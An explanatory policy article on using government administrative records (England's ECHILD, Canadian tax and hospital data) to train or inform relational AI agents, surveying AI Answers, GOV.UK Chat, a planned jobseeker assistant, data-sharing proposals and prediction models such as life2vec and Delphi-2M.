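# Governing the use of public-sector administrative data to build relational AI agents

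## What relational AI agents and administrative data are

Administrative data are the records that public bodies create while running services, such as hospital visits, school enrolment and benefit claims. A relational AI agent is an AI system that has a continuing relationship with a person, remembering them, adapting to them and acting on their behalf. Some proposals would combine the two, either by training AI models on the records of whole populations or by letting an agent consult one person's file while it helps that person over months or years. Much of the argument about whether governments should allow this depends on what the files contain and what the agents do.

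### What is in the records

*What is administrative data?*, a short guide from ADR UK, the programme that opens British government records to researchers, lists exam results, hospital appointments, tax records, births and marriages among its examples. Statistics Canada's *Administrative data* uses a broader definition that includes the operating records of private companies, though the dispute over AI agents mostly concerns data held by governments.

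In England, for example, a database called ECHILD (Education and Child Health Insights from Linked Data) joins hospital, school and social-care records for the country's children. *Data Resource Profile* (Mc Grath-Lone, Libuy and colleagues, 2021) lists its contents field by field.

A health record there might describe one hospital admission. It gives the patient's age, sex and ethnic group, up to 20 diagnoses and up to 24 operations as standard codes, the dates of the operations, the consultant's specialty, and the patient's local area with a measure of how deprived it is. An education record might be one pupil's line in the school census, which most state schools file every October, January and May. The line gives the pupil's age, gender, ethnicity, language, special educational needs, and whether they qualify for free school meals. A social-services record might be one child's entry in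 the Children in Need census. It gives the date someone referred the child to the council's social workers, a code for the category of need, and the start date of any child protection plan. Councils draw up these plans when they judge a child to be at risk of serious harm. In the *Children in need census 2026 to 2027 guide*, written for the councils that file the returns, the code N1 stands for "Abuse, neglect and exploitation" and N4 for "Family in acute stress".

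ECHILD covered about 14.7 million people in 2021. ADR UK's *Education and Child Health Insights from Linked Data* now describes around 21 million records for people born between September 1984 and August 2022, and a link from children to their mothers' health, education and social-care records.

No survey comes close to the coverage of these administrative data. The English hospital data capture 98% to 99% of all hospitalisations, according to *Educational attainment among primary school children with neurodisability*. The public hospitals that supply the data deliver 97% of children born in England, according to *Evaluation of variation in special educational needs provision*. Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues estimated that at least 92% of children have some education data in ECHILD. Most of the rest attend private schools.

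The records also span decades. Some of the social-care data start in 1995, hospital data in 1997 and school data in 2001, so a researcher can follow one person from birth to age 25. ADR UK's *Getting started with administrative data* lists this long coverage among the main attractions, along with the inclusion of groups that are hard to reach with surveys.

People can decline a survey, but they have much less say over an administrative record. Schools, councils and exam boards have a legal duty to supply pupil data to the Department for Education, and English law requires young people to stay in some form of education or training until 18. When a teacher refers a child to social workers, the child has no part in deciding what goes on the referral form, and a parent with a sick baby can hardly negotiate over what the hospital records. Administrative data are so complete partly because it is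 hard to refuse to be included, which matters when someone cites that completeness as a reason to use the data for a new purpose.

Finally, officials designed the categories for running programmes. English hospitals file their data mainly to get paid, and Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues warned that quality and completeness may vary with how much an item affects the payment. The primary diagnosis field is optional in the outpatient data, and 95% of records lack one. Researchers often use free school meals as a stand-in for low income, but the field shows that a child's parents receive certain means-tested benefits, so a poor family that claims none will not be counted as low-income. Labels also change. Officials reworded code N1 from "Abuse or neglect" to its present, longer form for the *Children in need census 2025 to 2026 guide* (2024). A model trained on twenty years of such codes would pick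 up changes in paperwork that look like changes in children's lives.

### Who holds them, and for what use

Primary use of a record supports the service for which staff created it, as when a doctor checks a patient's last operation before planning the next. Secondary use is use for any other purpose. ECHILD is entirely secondary use, because hospitals did not create their records to study school results. Training an AI model on such records would nearly always be secondary use as well. An agent that looks up a single record is harder to classify. If a school's own agent checks a pupil's support plan to arrange that support, it is doing roughly what the school's staff would do. If a housing agency's agent checks the same plan, it is using the record for a new purpose, even though the pupil may welcome the result.

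A data custodian is the public body or institution legally responsible for a set of records. In 2021, anyone who wanted to use ECHILD had to apply to two custodians: the Department for Education for the school and social-care records, and NHS Digital, which was the health service's data body at the time, for the hospital records. Custodians hold much of the practical power in this field because a proposal that needs four kinds of record may need four custodians to agree.

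De-identified data are records stripped of names and other direct identifiers. ECHILD contains no names, addresses, postcodes or dates of birth, but it includes sex, ethnic group, local area and the dates of operations. A combination of these may still be enough to identify a person, so researchers have to sign agreements not to try.

De-identification suits research because researchers do not need to know whose record is whose. It cannot protect people in the same way when an agent personalizes its help. To help a particular woman with her disability claim, for example, the agent must find her record and no one else's. The safety record of de-identified research therefore does not support a proposal for a personal agent, which would have to give up that protection.

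### From an exercise adviser to agents that act

The idea of a relational agent is older than today's language models. In the 2000s, Timothy Bickmore of Boston University School of Medicine and Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory used the term for programs and devices meant to form a lasting social and emotional bond with their users. Their paper *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* describes one they built, an animated exercise adviser called Laura that people talked to on their home computers for about ten minutes a day.

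Laura was simple by present standards. The researchers scripted all 30 daily conversations, and users replied by picking phrases from a menu. The novelty was a database that stored users' answers. When a user said she liked to exercise with a friend, the program could ask about it in a later session. Memory remained central to the work. Bickmore's Relational Agents Group describes its agents as explicitly designed "to remember past history and manage future expectations". Bickmore's talk *Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2008) listed both persistent memory and user identification among the possible components of such an agent.

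Bickmore and Picard tested Laura by randomly assigning 101 people to three groups for a month. One group used a version of Laura that made small talk, joked, expressed empathy and referred back to earlier conversations. The second used a version that kept to business. The third had no agent, but all three groups recorded their activity and received progress charts and reading on exercise. People liked the sociable version more and were more eager to continue with it. When offered a choice of farewells on the last day, 69% of the sociable version's users picked the sentimental one ("Take care Laura, I'll miss you"), compared with 35% of the businesslike version's users. Three people pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

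But they did not exercise more. Activity rose in all three groups during the month and fell back afterwards, with no significant difference between them. Among the least active participants, those with either version of Laura did better in the final week than those without an agent, but the sociable version had no advantage over the plain one. Bickmore and Picard noted that the study was too small and short to rule out a benefit. It does show that people can grow more attached to an agent without a matching gain, so how much people like a public service's agent may not show how much it helps them.

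Current agents differ from Laura in how they converse, what they store and what they can do. In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) describe systems that remember past contact, learn and adapt to a user's preferences, and act on the user's behalf. They are concerned that the risks seldom come from a single incident and instead build up through long use, while regulators tend to assess a system once before launch or at fixed intervals.

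Agent memory is what an agent stores about a person from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. ChatGPT shows how far it has come. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, in April 2024, saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that compiles memories from past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it released a more capable version. The system now updates old memories, for example by changing a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that they went. Users can read a summary and correct it. Unlike Laura's database, which held answers to questions that the researchers had written, ChatGPT's memory can include things the user mentioned in passing and never thought of as information to be stored. If a government ran such an agent, the memory would amount to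 a new administrative record, compiled from conversation.

The other large change is the ability to act. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes generative AI, which may describe what somebody should do, from agentic AI, which can attempt to do it. The guide uses scheduling a meeting to illustrate four levels. At the lowest, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the highest, the system monitors changes in people's availability and reschedules within set limits. The stakes would be higher if the system were handling a benefit renewal instead of a meeting.

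### Chatbots, risk scores and training

People often confuse relational agents with two other kinds of government AI. One is the information chatbot, which answers questions from public web pages and typically fails by giving a wrong answer. The Government of Canada (2025) has tested one, AI Answers, on its website. This kind of chatbot can explain who qualifies for a benefit without any information about the person asking, and it does not need to recognise that person the following week.

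A risk-scoring model takes fields from a person's record, such as age, past referrals and missed payments, and returns a number, usually to an official. It may use a great deal of personal data, but the person never converses with it and may not know it exists. A relational agent uses personal data as a risk-scoring model does and converses as a chatbot does, and it also has memory and the power to act.

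Evidence about one type of government AI does not carry over easily to another. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort these systems into five types, from hand-coded rules to agentic systems, because each type affects things like accountability and a citizen's ability to contest a decision differently. In their review of highly cited research in the field, 31% of papers motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. A scandal over a risk score is therefore weak evidence about conversational agents, and a successful chatbot trial is weak evidence that an agent with access to case files would be safe.

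Training a model is different from personalizing an agent. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using many people's records, and traces of those records may remain in the model that everybody then uses. Personalizing gives an existing model information about one person when that person needs help, without changing the weights. One company can do both with the same material. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs*, ChatGPT uses memories to tailor its replies, and OpenAI may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left a particular setting on. So restricting training on people's records doesn't restrict what an agent may look up or store, or vice versa.

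Personalizing is easier to undo, at least in principle, because someone can delete a stored fact, but doing so can take several steps. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory made from it, and that they should also remove the information from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

### An unsettled name

Few policy writers would use the term "relational AI agent". Researchers still use the older phrase "relational agents", which Verì (2026), in *Relic and Gumi*, applies to AI companions whose memory needs governing. Pi and colleagues prefer "Interactive AI". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses "agentic AI" for language models and similar systems joined to tools that include databases and memory, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ICO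 publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* says that this term has no legal definition. Writers on digital government use "citizen agent", which a post on Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls a "nebulous container" for systems that differ in design, in authority and in who controls them.

The word "relational" has another meaning in British debates about public services. In *Relational digital futures*, Dent uses it for services that start from mutual trust and respond to the individual, as opposed to services that treat claimants as likely cheats. An AI agent could remember everything about a claimant and still be part of a service that distrusts them. Readers can therefore learn little from a project's label, and need to ask whether the system trains on personal records, retrieves them or does neither, and what it stores afterwards.

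### The governing problem

There is a good case for a public service that knows the people it deals with. Québec's 2025 overhaul of social assistance removed the officials who had each followed a client's file from beginning to end, and divided their tasks among staff in different regions. One man killed himself after staff wrongly told him that he was ineligible, and Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, reported that having nobody who knew his file had made the mistake worse. An agent with a long memory might restore some of that continuity, but it can also keep repeating a wrong entry.

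The same knowledge can also be used for enforcement. US officials have combined sensitive data from several federal agencies and used AI to speed up immigration enforcement and deportations, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Do you trust AI to deliver your EI?*. The centre also quotes the scholar Alison Stanger, who says AI developers prize government databases because they offer "verified records of actual human behavior across entire populations". When Laura was the state of the art, Bickmore and Picard warned that an agent people come to trust could become a source of manipulation and possibly of control. An agent that offers help before anyone asks also has to keep checking who might need it, which the Apolitical post describes as "continuous assessment of the citizen".

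Governments can also lose the data. The new risks the ICO identifies include the concentration of personal information in assistant agents, purposes set too broadly, and connections to databases that the task does not require. When agencies keep separate files, people may have to give the same information several times, but the separation also limits how much data a single breach or ministerial order can affect.

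A nineteen-year-old who spent part of her childhood on a child protection plan has an administrative record of it, stored as a code and a date. An agent that could see this record might spare her from explaining her history again to a college, a housing office and a doctor. The same record could lead an official to watch her more closely once she has a child of her own, and if a breach exposed it, nobody could make it secret again.

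## What has been proposed and what already runs

The Canadian and British governments have each tested a chatbot that answers general questions and keeps personal information out. They have also promised assistants that are more personal, for students in Canada and jobseekers in Britain. An economist has proposed that Canada go much further and let private firms train models on confidential tax and hospital data. The table sorts these projects by how they handle personal records.

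| Project | Use of personal records | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Answers (Canada) | None; it blocks questions that contain personal details | Three trials, the last ending in January 2026; officials expect a launch by March 2027 |
| GOV.UK Chat (UK) | None; it filters out personal details | Open to users of the GOV.UK app since March 2026 |
| GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers | Agent memory; no stated access to government files | Announced in January 2026, to start with a pilot |
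| AI agents for students (Canada) | None stated | Promised in June 2026, with no dedicated funding |
| Energy-bill project (UK) | Would combine three departments' data to find households in need | Test project launched in January 2026 |
| Sen's proposal (Canada) | Training on many people's records | Proposal only |

None of the assistants in the table has a stated power to look up a person's government file.

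### Chatbots that keep personal information out

When someone asks AI Answers a question, it searches Canadian government websites, downloads the relevant pages and writes a short reply with a link. In the trials it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. It blocks any question that contains identifying information, according to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025). The designers also cut the question limit from 400 characters to 260, because longer questions were often confusing or included attempts to manipulate the system. This leaves people little room to explain their circumstances, even anonymously.

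The Canada.ca Experience Office reports 7,851 questions over the three trials.

| Trial | Questions | Accuracy | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

The accuracy figures come from samples that experts marked, with some automatic marking in the third trial. The office gives the size of the first sample as 800 questions in one passage and as 13% of the total, or about 230, in another. The smaller number fits better with its statement that experts evaluated 30% of questions overall.

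Accuracy rose while satisfaction fell. The office notes that the third trial covered more complex topics, such as employment insurance and public-service pensions. Accurate answers may also be of limited use. In the second trial, experts judged 95% of answers accurate but only 80.5% both fully correct and useful. Answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain errors, which is a small difference in a short chat but a greater concern for a relational agent that would answer follow-up questions for months.

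In a presentation published by the Canada School of Public Service, the AI Answers team said ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of Canada.ca questions, lower than AI Answers. The team had an interest in the result, and newer versions of ChatGPT may do better, but the gap is a reason to tie a government assistant to government sources.

A sample exchange shows the limits of this design. A pensioner received tax refunds by direct deposit but still got cheques from Old Age Security, a federal pension. AI Answers explained that the two programs do not automatically share bank details and told the pensioner to sign up for direct deposit again. The answer was helpful, but an agent with access to both files and permission to act could have fixed the problem.

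AI Answers is not yet a permanent service. The Government of Canada's guidance for departments expects it to launch in the 2026–27 financial year.

Britain is further ahead and already runs a public chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots over 18 months. The Government Digital Service then opened it to everyone with the GOV.UK app, quietly in March 2026 and officially in May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had used it in the app by the official launch. The chatbot draws on 80,000 pages of government guidance but "does not attempt to provide advice". It warns people not to share personal information and filters out any they share anyway.

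People want more than general guidance. One reader replied to the launch announcement with a passport number and a visa application number, both omitted from the published comment, and asked staff to check why an electronic visa would not link to an account. This person needed someone to open the file. Another reader asked what people without a smartphone should do, and staff replied that the chatbot was available only in the app, though the website remained open to all.

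### Assistants that would remember people

The planned GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers would be much closer to a relational agent. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to help build it. According to the company, the assistant would give career advice, help people find training, explain what support is available and direct them to the right service. It would also keep track of earlier conversations so that people don't have to start again at each visit. Users would control what it remembers and could opt out at any time.

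Anthropic's announcement does not mention a connection to benefit or tax files, so the assistant may have only the information jobseekers give it. This would avoid many of the difficulties of secondary use, but it would also limit the help. For example, the assistant could not explain why a payment stopped without access to the claim. A jobseeker might also tell it things that no benefits office has on file, such as a drinking problem or a plan to leave a partner, so its memory could be sensitive even without any government records.

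In its national strategy, "AI for All", the Canadian government promises all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents", which it describes as "capable, personal AI tools" (ISED, the federal industry department, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy on 4 June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). The promise is among the government's plans for teaching people to use AI, and nothing in the strategy links the agents to school, health or benefit records. "Personal" may mean only that each student gets an account.

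Nobody has explained what "trusted" means either. In *Access Without Architecture*, Dharia (2026) asks who will certify the providers and what will happen to the student data that passes through their systems. The strategy includes a plan for a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products, but the promise to students does not mention it. Dharia also points out that the federal government cannot direct universities, because education is a provincial matter, and that it has dedicated no funding to the promise. The planned Canadian computing infrastructure is about five years away, so students would meanwhile use platforms subject to other countries' laws.

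The government has moved faster on the training courses than on the agents. By mid-November 2026 it had launched a three-hour AI course for post-secondary students and another for teachers, and planned to launch a 90-minute course for the general public in December. Cole (2026), in *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month*, reports on all three courses and does not mention the agents. When the strategy launched, The Canadian Press described it as light on timelines and details (*5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*, CFJC Today, 2026).

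If the agents are introduced, whether they have memory will matter a great deal. An agent with memory that a student used throughout a four-year degree could hold a record of failed courses, money worries and requests for disability support. A university might want that record to spot students at risk of dropping out, and the strategy has no rule for such a case.

The strategy's plans for the rest of the public service are also general. The government intends to buy AI systems faster through an Office of Digital Transformation, recruit technical staff, and use AI to process applications and reduce paperwork, with a human involved in "meaningful decisions". One of the more specific projects is a $50 million modernization of Job Bank, the federal employment site, which would use AI to match people's skills profiles to vacancies. This service would be personalized but would not involve conversation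 or a lasting relationship.

### Joining up records to find people

An agent can draw on several departments' records only if someone has connected those records. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) describes five small projects that the British government launched on 26 January 2026 to test such connections.

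The energy project is the most relevant to the use of personal records. It would combine data from the energy department, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority so that households entitled to help with their bills could receive it "without lengthy admin". Another project explores whether closer integration of services could spare disabled people and those with long-term conditions from having to explain their health repeatedly. A third is a data platform to help the health service and researchers plan adult social care.

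The announcement's specific plans for AI are in the other two projects, which use no personal records. One would convert weather data into formats suitable for AI tools, and the other would do the same for legal documents to give small businesses easier access to guidance. For energy bills and disability, the government describes connected data and less form-filling, but no conversational agent.

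That may be a sensible order. If three departments can establish that a household qualifies, they can reduce its bill without an agent. An agent is more useful where the government cannot settle the matter from its records, for instance because someone's health has changed or the person must choose between two kinds of support.

All five began as tests. The government that launched them has since left office, so their future depends on its successor. GOV.UK now labels the announcement as the work of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government".

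### Letting firms train on confidential data

Anindya Sen, an economics professor, wants Canada to open some of its records to companies. *The Missing Pillar of Canada's AI Strategy* (Sen, 2026), a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, argues that Ottawa has spent heavily on computing power, research and skills but has neglected data. Most of the data that firms use to train AI is proprietary, and its owners have little reason to share it, so start-ups and university researchers begin at a disadvantage. Markets where people sell their own data could help but have been slow to develop, partly because they have few buyers and sellers.

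Statistics Canada holds data that no start-up could collect for itself. Its Longitudinal Administrative Databank has followed 20% of Canadian tax filers since 1982, recording their income, benefits, marital status and, for immigrants, the year and category of their arrival. The National Ambulatory Care Reporting System covers millions of visits to emergency departments, day surgeries and clinics, including how ill the patients were and how long they waited. Any number of firms can use the data without depleting them, and because coverage is near-universal, a model trained on them should be less skewed towards the customers of any one company.

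Sen's most persuasive example is a model that learns from emergency records how waiting times affect the risk of death or deterioration. Doctors could use it to see which patients cannot safely wait, and health ministries to decide where more capacity would save the most lives.

Sen's list of possible uses also includes predicting credit defaults and segmenting customers, from which the people in the records have less to gain. A bank with a better model for predicting defaults may refuse loans to some of the people whose tax returns were used to train the model. None of the listed uses is a relational agent, although a company could build a model trained this way into one.

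Sen proposes reviewing firms' requests for access rather than handing over the files. The plan would start with a pilot, perhaps limited to firms subject to Canadian privacy law. A firm would have to explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would do, and a committee would then judge whether access would benefit society. This resembles the current system for academics, who must pass a criminal record check and work in a secure centre, where staff inspect their results before release.

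Sen also recommends several technical protections:

- Under federated learning, a model goes to where the data are stored, so the data need not move. Statistics Canada could run a firm's model on confidential records and return only the resulting weights.
- Synthetic data are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones.
- Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. Statisticians achieve it by adding calibrated random noise.

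Each protection has a weakness. A firm that receives only a model's weights may still receive traces of people's records. Sen concedes that differential privacy reduces accuracy, which could weaken the models firms want to build, and that people have identified individuals in supposedly de-identified data.

The paper's most original proposal is to write a social-benefit test into privacy law. Sen bases it on a simple model. Let *d* be the amount of data that a custodian releases. The benefit to society, *B(d)*, rises at first and then levels off, because beyond some point more data add little information. The custodian pays a cost, *C(d)*, for storage, security and access. People in the records face an expected harm, *H(d)*, which combines the chance of a privacy breach with the damage it would do, and which grows faster and faster as more data go out. The custodian should keep releasing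 data until the benefit of a little more equals the added cost plus the added harm:

*B′(d) = C′(d) + H′(d)*

If the custodian ignored *H* and counted only its own costs, it would release too much.

This model is a clear way to think about the problem, but it does not support Sen's complaint that Canadian custodians share too little. In the model, a custodian that considers only its own costs shares too much. Sen's evidence of excessive caution comes from outside the model, mainly from expert panels on health data. The explanation, which is plausible, is that custodians fear liability for a breach and gain nothing directly from the research. A test could help such a custodian by making clear when it may share data.

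The test would depend on accurate numbers, and the harm is hard to quantify. One person might lose a job over a leaked psychiatric admission, while another might not be harmed. The measure of benefit has a more basic flaw. For private applicants, Sen would measure success by the firm's commercial results and the likely effect on Canadian innovation. A profitable credit-scoring product would therefore pass even if it left the people in the records worse off.

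In *Data Supply Chains Are a Missing Link in Canada’s AI Strategy*, the C.D. Howe Institute's press release for the paper, Sen calls it a mistake to frame the issue as a choice between innovation and privacy. In the paper's model, however, sharing data always reduces privacy to some extent. Good safeguards can limit that loss, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it.

Public trust, which Sen says must be maintained, is a further difficulty. Sen describes the data as "based on surveys of the Canadian public", who see the benefits of sharing their information, but neither of the two datasets is a survey. Canadians file tax returns because the law requires it and go to emergency departments because they are ill, so their presence in the data doesn't show whether they would want a company to use it. In 2018, Statistics Canada caused public concern when it asked a credit agency for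 individuals' financial transactions and credit histories without their consent. The public is unlikely to be more comfortable with the government giving data to companies.

Canadian privacy regulators have also been strict about training data, finding that OpenAI broke the law partly by training ChatGPT on publicly accessible web data without meeting consent requirements. ITIF's *Canada’s Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026) argues that the decision was misguided. Sen's plan differs because it relies on de-identified data and new legislation, but many people would consider their tax history more sensitive than something they had posted online.

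It is also unclear how many firms would apply. Private-sector researchers can already apply to use some Statistics Canada data for a fee, but Sen found no strong evidence that they do, and no explanation of why not. Sen expects firms to find the existing procedure slow and burdensome. Speeding it up would mean relaxing some of the checks meant to make the plan acceptable, unless Statistics Canada ran the models itself. In Ontario, staff at ICES, a health research institute, have worked this way since 2016, carrying out approved analyses for private-sector researchers, who do not typically receive the patient records.

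Sen warns that Canada could fall behind countries building shared data systems, but the foreign examples are not close matches. The American Genesis Mission would use federal scientific datasets to train models and build agents, and scientific measurements raise fewer privacy problems than tax files. China's data exchanges let buyers analyse data without seeing the raw records, but the Chinese state keeps broad access. Sen says Britain and other European countries do not offer firms such access to confidential data. He sees this as a chance for Canada to lead, though it also means there is little experience to learn from.

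The federal government has not adopted the pilot. In "AI for All" it agrees with part of the diagnosis, calling data a "strategic national asset" and saying that much of it remains out of innovators' reach. But its new data funding goes to two health platforms, VITAL and the Health Sector Data Space, not to commercial training on Statistics Canada's files.

### What people could gain

The strongest argument for giving agents access to records is that governments already have much of the information they keep asking people for. *The Missing Half of Canada's AI Strategy* (Spencer, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who moves from Halifax to Calgary and has to prove her identity, licence and health coverage to four systems. People who apply for income-tested benefits routinely resubmit income, address and family details that some public office already holds. An agent that could fetch these facts,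 with the applicant's agreement, would save time for the applicant and the staff who check the forms.

A relational agent could also help people who never apply for benefits. A chatbot such as GOV.UK Chat only responds to questions, so it is of little use to someone who has never heard of a benefit. An agent that could detect a fall in income might tell a family about help with energy bills before the family fell into debt. The people who gained most would often be those least able to cope with forms, including people who are ill, recently bereaved or not fluent in the official language.

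Some evidence suggests that AI with access to live records can do good. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, CHARTWatch monitors patients' data and warns staff when someone is likely to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned it on, according to a study that ISED cites in the strategy. The result shows that keeping AI away from personal records can leave people worse off, but it does not show that a relational agent would work, because CHARTWatch has no relationship with patients.

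Supporters also argue for independence from foreign firms. The government warns in "AI for All" that Canadian data on foreign platforms can fall under other countries' laws. It plans a public supercomputer by 2031 and support for Canadian models. A public agent running on Canadian infrastructure could give people an alternative to telling an American company about their debts or health.

The current projects do not offer that independence. AI Answers used an OpenAI model in its trials, although its designers say they can replace the model with another. The British jobseekers' assistant will run on Claude. Anthropic says its engineers will work alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself. That would reduce Britain's dependence on Anthropic's staff, but the government still would not own the model, and Anthropic could change its price or withdraw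 it.

The measured gains from the assistants are modest. In the first AI Answers trial, 22% of the people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office, and 52% said the chatbot had saved them time searching and reading. People who leave feedback may not be typical, and the chatbot had no access to records. The larger gains supporters expect, such as families receiving benefits they would have missed, are still predictions in these Canadian and British projects.

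### When the records disagree

An agent can spare people from filling in forms only if the records it relies on are correct, and government records often conflict. Spencer argues that an AI assistant could guide the nurse through Alberta's forms and compare her records, but could not legitimately decide which record Alberta should treat as authoritative. That decision depends on the law and each institution's mandate, and a more capable model would not settle it.

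If a woman separated from her husband in March, the tax agency may still list her as married because she has not yet filed a return, while the housing office lists her as a single parent. Both records were correct when staff made them. A caseworker who noticed the conflict could ask her about it. An agent might do the same, but if its designers had set it to rely on the tax record, it could calculate her benefits as if she still had access to her husband's income. If it could also act on that calculation, it might send the mistake to other offices before anyone noticed.

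In *Public Sector Data Interoperability and Responsible Adoption of AI in Canada*, Dudoit, Labillois and Oliveira (2026) draw a similar conclusion from a January 2026 panel on government data, writing that effective and responsible AI "cannot precede the organization of data". They blame organisational culture and decision-making more than technology. Cooperation between the federal, provincial and territorial governments depends heavily on informal arrangements and personal trust, and some provinces have far better data systems than others. They warn that without reliable shared data, AI could leave public services more fragmented and reduce public trust in governments.

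Their paper is a call to action addressed to Canada's political leaders, and it describes problems more than it measures them. Spencer does report that only 29% of Canadian health-care providers shared patient information electronically outside their own practices. When departments checked the chatbot's replies in the AI Answers trials, one found that its own public web pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms, and another found gaps and passages that were not in plain language. Readers can often spot an outdated web page, but few people ever see the files that several agencies hold on them, so mistakes in those files may last longer.

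The objection is strong against an agent that would search all of a person's files, but much weaker against one that requests a single fact from one office. The Canada Revenue Agency already holds the authoritative income record for most Canadians, so an agent could confirm an applicant's income there without anyone first reconciling the country's hospital, school and housing data. The agent would still need a rule for recent changes, such as a lost job, that the last tax return does not show.

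Spencer favours a system in which each record stays with the institution responsible for it and an authorised service requests only the fact it needs. The system would log every request, and people could see what a service had asked for, correct errors and challenge decisions. Estonia and Finland jointly manage software called X-Road that works on this principle. Since December 2023, a European Union system has let public authorities fetch official documents from another member state at a person's request.

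Such an exchange would suit retrieval, but Spencer states that authority to exchange information for a service "is not authority to train a model", and that each purpose needs its own legal basis. Canada could therefore build what a helpful agent needs without accepting Sen's proposal. A firm could also train a model on twenty years of tax records without making it any easier for a nurse to prove that she has a licence.

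The main obstacle may be money. A province that connects its records pays immediately, while many of the benefits go to other governments and to people who move away. Spencer suggests sharing the funding and starting with one service, such as checking income for benefits or confirming professional licences. Canada would choose the service within a year, sign the agreements and build the connections within three, and have it running at full scale within five, by 2031.

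## How government records get into an AI agent

A government record can enter an AI agent by four routes, and one agent may use all of them. Developers can train the agent's model on the records of many people. They can let the agent call a separate predictive model that returns a number. The agent can look up a person's file during a conversation with them, or it can store what the person tells it.

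Suppose a mother asks a public AI agent what support her family can get. Her seven-year-old son has cerebral palsy. Her country pays a disability allowance to any child with his condition, whatever the parents earn, and gives grants for adapting a home to families below an income limit. The boy's diagnosis is in a hospital's records, and the mother's income is in the tax authority's.

### Training a model on many people's records

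Government records must be converted into a form that a model can read before it can train on them. An early example is life2vec, which Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. They built the model from Danish registers of taxable income and hospital visits between 2008 and 2015, converting each entry into tokens, the units that a language model processes in place of words. A job in archiving and copying, code 9210 in the register, became the token POS_9210. They divided income into 100 levels, each with its own token. A record of a month's pay might take up to seven tokens, and a hospital visit two or three. Each event also carries the person's age and the number of days since the start of 2008.

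The researchers put each person's events in date order, hid some of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the rest. Training adjusts the model's weights to make correct predictions more likely. The researchers didn't give the model the order of the 100 income tokens, but it learned to arrange them from lowest to highest.

The researchers then trained the model further on particular tasks, including estimating which people aged 35 to 55 would die within four years. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the methods they compared it with. Five people whom the model ranked among the least likely to die did die, two of them in accidents. The model also predicted answers to four personality questions better than an older kind of neural network, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

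The data used to train life2vec left out anyone with fewer than 12 income entries in 2015, so the model learned little about people with patchy records. Savcisens and colleagues call it a research prototype, and the rules for data held by Statistics Denmark forbid using such a model to profile people or make automated decisions about them. Using life2vec to help an agent advise one mother would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

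### Learning to predict the next event

Unlike Life2vec, which learned by filling gaps in records of past events in people's lives, Delphi-2M learns to predict the next event in a person's health history, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research study that links people's own answers to their medical and death records.

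The researchers wrote each history as pairs of an age and a token, such as 52 and type 2 diabetes. Given a history, the model assigns a rate, λ, to each of more than 1,000 possible next events. The chance that event *j* comes next is its share of the total:

*P(j) = λⱼ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)*

The average wait until the next event is 1 divided by the sum of these same rates. Suppose only three events could come next for a 50-year-old man: asthma, at a rate of 0.03 a year; diabetes, at 0.015; and a heart attack, at 0.005. The rates add up to 0.05, so asthma has a 60% chance of coming first, and the average wait for the first of the three is 20 years.

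The training software compares these chances with what happened. If the man developed asthma next, the software computes a penalty of −log *P*(asthma), which is about 0.5 if the model had given asthma a 60% chance and 2.3 if it had given only 10%. A second penalty covers the timing. The software changes the model's weights slightly to reduce both penalties, and repeats this over all the histories. After training, researchers can simulate a future by drawing an event according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the person's history and running the model again.

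Shmatko and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to someone who gets a disease than to someone who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It scored 0.67 on the registers of 1.9 million Danes without retraining. Predicting what would happen to a particular person was much harder. In the first year of simulation, 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone.

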